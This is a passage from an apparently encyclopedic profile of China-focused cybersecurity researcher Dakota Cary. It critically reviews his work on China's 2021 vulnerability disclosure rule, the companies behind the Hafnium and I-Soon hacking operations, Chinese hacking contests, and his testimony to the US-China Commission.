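None of this undermines Cary's main concern that Beijing had put itself in a position to see flaws early. Kozy suggested paying researchers through an escrow account that held the money for a time, to give them a reason to wait and report to American firms. According to the Commission's transcript, he said that he and Cary shared this recommendation. It would work only if researchers were willing to keep a flaw from their own government, and Alibaba's punishment had just shown them the risk of doing so.

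### The Commission's 2022 report

The Commission cited Cary repeatedly in its annual report later that year, mostly on how Chinese institutions work. The topics included joint laboratories run by universities and the PLA, hacking contests and cyber ranges, and how China had copied American standards for security degrees. The Commission also repeated his "bold admission" remark about Shanghai Jiao Tong without mentioning the more innocent reading.

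Cary's clearest influence on the report may be its wording about the vulnerability rule. He had testified that the rule "effectively weaponizes the cybersecurity researcher ecosystem in China", and one of the report's key findings was that Chinese legislation "weaponizes" the country's security industry and research. Kozy also made the underlying point at the hearing, and the researchers Devin Thorne and Samantha Hoffman had warned in 2021 that the rule could help Chinese espionage.

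The Commission adopted much less of his policy advice. The main text of its section on cyber capabilities leaves out the payment table, the family visas and the high schools. Instead of using the Entity List, the Commission recommended that the Treasury ban investment and other financial transactions with Chinese entities involved in state-sponsored hacking of Americans. This was closer to what Segal and DeSombre had proposed.

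The ban would expressly cover universities "affiliated with" APT groups. The Commission had accepted Cary's view that most Chinese universities probably take no direct part in hacking, but its recommendation did not distinguish between the degrees of involvement he had described. Zhejiang, whose graduates he wanted the United States to welcome, could fall under the ban if supplying recruits counts as affiliation.

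## Research and public comment since leaving CSET

### The 2021 vulnerability rule

Cary wrote about China's 2021 vulnerability rule at CSET, and it has remained a subject of much of his writing since. Three Chinese agencies issued the rule on 12 July 2021. Ten days later, Cary warned in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that it threatened cybersecurity. The title of his opinion piece, *China's New Software Policy Weaponizes Cybersecurity Research*, used the verb "weaponize", which he repeated in his testimony and the Commission later adopted.

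The rule's official purpose is defensive. According to Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), it is meant to make companies patch flaws promptly and help users take precautions. DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019) shows that an earlier draft had the same aim.

In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced where reports of software flaws go. The rule normally stops researchers in China from publishing a flaw before a patch exists, but allows them to tell the product's maker. The maker must then inform the industry ministry within 48 hours. The ministry shares its reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency team, which defends networks. The emergency team supplies vulnerability data to partner organisations, including the Beijing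 office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, Beijing TopSec and a research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

| Step | Documented | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Company to ministry | The 48-hour duty, and a handful of foreign firms on a ministry database's list of contributors | How many companies comply |
| Ministry to emergency team | The rule's requirement to share | How quickly this happens, and whether a patch comes first |
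| Emergency team to MSS office | The office's place on the partner list | Which reports the office receives |
| MSS office to hackers | No direct evidence for flaws reported under the rule | That hackers receive the useful ones |

For the last step, Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with hackers to equip "would be negligent" if they ignored the reports. They also have a precedent from 2017, when the security firm Recorded Future found statistical signs that the MSS delayed publishing serious flaws from its own database while its hackers used them. But those flaws had gone straight to the MSS, whereas reports under the rule pass through two other bodies first. Cary and Del Rosso themselves compare vulnerabilities to raspberries, which go bad fast, and cite an average of nine days between the disclosure of a flaw and its patch. A slow ministry could use up most of that time, although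 hackers could still attack users who installed the patch late.

It is also unclear whom the rule binds. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a law firm's commentary (Duan and Xie, 2021), lists the 48-hour duty only for companies that supply the product. The rule only encourages others to report. Cary had assumed in his testimony that the rule bound individual researchers, but by 2023 he and Del Rosso accepted that it does not expressly do so. Alibaba's punishment over Log4j, which was not its own product, suggests that Beijing may expect more than the text requires.

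Duan and Xie list the database of the China Information Security Assessment Center, another name for the MSS's 13th Bureau, among the places where people may voluntarily report flaws. The rule therefore openly invites people to send flaws to an intelligence service, which is simpler evidence of the ministry's role than the chain of databases.

The MSS database also receives flaws from security companies through a scheme that does not depend on the rule. By 2023, 151 companies had joined, up from 15 in 2016. Those in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the members together must submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Their summary presents this requirement as the number the MSS actually receives. Outsiders cannot check how many flaws the companies submit,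 because the database does not credit flaws to them.

### Other readings of the rule

Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and called the rule a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this as a sign that fears of stockpiling had probably come true. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too short a period to establish a trend, but they cite the same increase in their conclusion as evidence that hackers are getting flaws through the partner organisations.

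They were right to be cautious. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* reports that known Chinese use of zero-days fell from twelve in 2023 to five in 2024, although the firm still thinks China probably has one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. These counts are small and include only detected attacks, so they cannot settle the question.

Another worry was that Chinese researchers would stop reporting flaws to foreign companies. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), an Atlantic Council study, examined this using the credits that five large vendors publish with their patches. It tentatively found no effect, according to SC Magazine's *Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China's vulnerability law*. Cary and Del Rosso cite the study as evidence of a decline in reports to foreign firms, but the decline they describe came from companies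 that the United States had put on the Entity List before the rule existed. This is an argument against listing two universities, as Cary had suggested, since a listing may deprive American companies of useful reports.

Reports about industrial equipment may be an exception. The emergency team's database published a few hundred flaws in such equipment a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry is not telling manufacturers about the flaws reported to it. Researchers may also have stopped sending reports to a voluntary database once a compulsory one existed.

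Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that the rule could help defenders. Chinese security firms can learn to detect an attack before a patch exists if they can see the ministry's reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm. The two call this a significant advantage over the American system. But elsewhere they argue that collecting flaws would do little for American defence, and that this casts doubt on China's motives. That argument contradicts their point about Chinese defenders. The rule most likely helps both defenders and spies.

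The US government also keeps some flaws for its own use. It decides which ones through a review that generally favours disclosure, according to Recorded Future (2025), and it does not compel companies to hand flaws over. Cary and Del Rosso advised against copying China and wanted the organisations that verify and number flaws to work faster, so that every defender would learn of them sooner. The Chinese rule was still part of the country's cybersecurity law in 2026, according to the legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

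### The companies behind Hafnium

In July 2025 Cary investigated the companies behind Hafnium, a Chinese hacking group that became famous in 2021 for breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers and is now also called Silk Typhoon. He published the results in *China's Covert Capabilities: Silk Spun From Hafnium*, a report for SentinelLabs, the research team of his employer, SentinelOne.

Cary started with a US indictment released that month, which accused Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu of hacking for the MSS bureau in Shanghai while they worked at two private companies. No one had publicly linked either company to Hafnium. Cary searched corporate records for Zhang's employer, Shanghai Firetech, and identified Zhang's business partners. One of them, Firetech's chief executive Yin Wenji, had given a talk in 2015 on recovering files from encrypted Apple computers. Cary also found a Firetech subsidiary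 in Chongqing that may be larger than its parent.

He then searched Firetech's intellectual property filings and found more than ten patents for tools that hackers could use. These included tools for collecting data from Apple computers, routers and mobile phones, decrypting hard drives, and remotely controlling a household's computer network. No security firm had reported that Hafnium could attack Apple devices.

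Cary concluded that tracking named hacking groups misses the firms behind them. If Firetech sold a tool to an MSS office in another city, break-ins using it might look different from Hafnium's, and analysts might give them a different name. One name can also cover hackers from several companies, and US indictments had by then tied at least three to Hafnium. The Hacker News' *Chinese firms linked to Silk Typhoon* (2025) quotes Cary calling this "an important deficiency" in how the industry attributes attacks.

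He is right that a label is a poor guide to everything a company can do, and the indictments support this even without the patents. But labels are still useful, because a company under attack has to recognise the intruder's tools immediately, and the indictment that exposed Firetech came more than four years after the Exchange break-ins.

The patents are weaker evidence, because a patent does not prove that a tool works, that the company sold it or that anyone used it against a target. Cary acknowledged that Firetech might never have used any of these tools in an attack, but argued that a company selling them for defence would advertise them, and he found no advertising. However, many of the filings describe "evidence collection" software, which police forensic units also need, and a company that supplies the police may have little reason to advertise. Cary also calls them "intellectual property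 rights filings", so some may be software copyright registrations, which would reveal even less about whether the tools work. The filings are a reason to investigate his statement to The Record that the company "serves other offensive missions not tied to the Hafnium cluster", but they do not establish it.

Cary was more speculative about how Hafnium got the Exchange flaws. On 5 January 2021 a researcher in Taiwan known as Orange Tsai announced he had found a powerful vulnerability, and Hafnium began exploiting the same flaws that month. Cary suggested the Shanghai bureau might have stolen the research and passed it to Xu and Zhang. He had no evidence of a theft, but the idea is reasonable because, according to an earlier indictment, another MSS office had given malware to its contractors.

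### The I-Soon leak

On 16 February 2024 somebody began posting thousands of chat messages and other internal files from I-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government clients, on GitHub. Cary and his colleague Aleksandar Milenkoski analysed the files that month in SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*. The company appeared to have hacked at least 14 governments, as well as universities and pro-democracy groups in Hong Kong. It earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry, and its employees complained about their pay.

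Cary and Milenkoski said the authenticity of the leaked I-Soon files was undecided, although the contents matched earlier research on hacking groups. Their caution was sensible so soon after the leak, but the evidence that the files are genuine has since become strong. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, had high confidence in their authenticity, and the United States later indicted I-Soon employees.

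The two concluded that I-Soon's past targets were a poor guide to its future ones, although security firms often use a group's past targets to warn customers about what it will attack next. I-Soon competed for small jobs from many agencies, so its next target depended on which client hired it. The same is probably true of similar contractors, but less so of a firm like Firetech, which allegedly took its orders from one MSS bureau.

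### Hacking contests

In *Capture the (red) flag*, Cary and Benincasa (2024) counted 129 hacking contests in China since 2004, of which 54 recurred. Most are "capture the flag" events, where teams break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of data. The MSS, the PLA and the police ministry all sponsor major contests. The largest, the police ministry's Wangding Cup, had more than 35,000 participants in one year.

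The attendance figures are rough because Cary and Benincasa could not tell when the same person entered twice, and they filled in missing years with averages. The number of contests is also uncertain. In the conference talk *A Walking Red Flag (With Yellow Stars)*, Cary (2024) put it at more than 150 since 2017.

Some contests help the state find recruits. Semi-finalists in one contest that the MSS co-founded go into a national talent database, though Cary and Benincasa found so little about it that they wondered whether it was in use. They also described the Zhujian Cup, which a university with defence ties held in December 2023. Students had to pass a political background check, keep the event secret, and promise to delete any data they took and any backdoors they left.

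Cary and Benincasa suspected that the students were attacking a real foreign target, but acknowledged they had "no conclusive proof". Their best evidence is the promise to delete backdoors, since a practice network has nothing worth protecting. But an authorised test of a working Chinese network would require similar promises, and might also be secret.

The evidence that contests supply flaws for spying is limited too. Lawfare reported only two known cases of hackers exploiting a flaw shortly after its disclosure at a contest or conference. The targets were Uyghurs and Hong Kong democracy groups. Cary and Benincasa advised other countries to support contests but not to copy China's system, which they thought was wasteful because it had so many national events.

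### Two students from Cisco's academy

In SentinelOne's *Malicious Apprentice*, Cary traced two men linked to Salt Typhoon to a student contest. Qiu Daibing and Yu Yang co-own a company that the United States and its allies named in an advisory on the group. Both names appear among the 2012 winners of a contest run by Cisco's training academy, when both students attended Southwest Petroleum University. The academy taught students about some of the Cisco products that Salt Typhoon later exploited.

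To rule out a coincidence, Cary estimated how many people in China are called Qiu Daibing. He multiplied the share with that surname, 0.27%, by the share with that given name, 0.000845%, and got 3,194 people. He seems to have misplaced the decimal point, because his percentages imply about 32 people, which strengthens his case. Even better evidence is that both names appear together at the university and in the company's records, in the same province. Cary's conclusion that they are "almost certainly" the same men is justified.

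The men's own role in the hacking is less clear. Cary wrote that they hacked more than 80 telecommunications companies, but owning a company that took part does not prove that they did the hacking themselves. A prize from 2012 also does not show that the training helped them. ITPro's *Researchers claim Salt Typhoon masterminds learned their trade at Cisco Network Academy* notes that more than 200,000 people in China have taken Cisco's courses, and Cary himself wrote that the programme was "not cause for concern". But he suggested that such training might become less worthwhile for Western companies as China replaces their products.

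### Press comment and recent statements on AI

Journalists usually quote Cary about his own reports or a new leak. Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* (September 2023) quoted him calling the vulnerability rule "a bit of a sea change", and The World published a podcast interview with him on the same subject in January 2024. He commented on I-Soon in Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024), and on the Firetech patents in The Hacker News in July 2025.

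The last two quotations match the summaries of his SentinelOne reports almost word for word. Journalists who cover his work this way spread his findings without testing them. They also publicise his employer, which sells security products.

AI was central to Cary's first reports, but he appears to have published nothing about it under his name in 2025 or 2026. His colleagues wrote the passages on AI in SentinelOne's *Cybersecurity 2026* (2025), a set of staff forecasts. One of them, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, predicted that attackers would make good use of AI long before defenders did. That forecast doesn't show whether Cary still holds the view of AI that he published in 2021. His closest recent remark is in the 2024 I-Soon report, where he and Milenkoski wrote that machine translation had let many more analysts read the leaked files. They thought analysts would still need China specialists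 to understand how the people and companies were connected.

In his own forecast for 2026, Cary expected contract hackers to use China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the government's next economic goals, to decide what to steal. They would read the detailed versions from individual ministries and work out which foreign technologies Chinese buyers would pay for. The leaked I-Soon files support the general idea that customers determine the targets. However, the clients he and Milenkoski described were government agencies, so the leak is weak evidence that contractors choose technologies from industrial plans. Cary told readers whose industries appeared in the plans to "buckle up", and the article ends by inviting them to contact SentinelOne.
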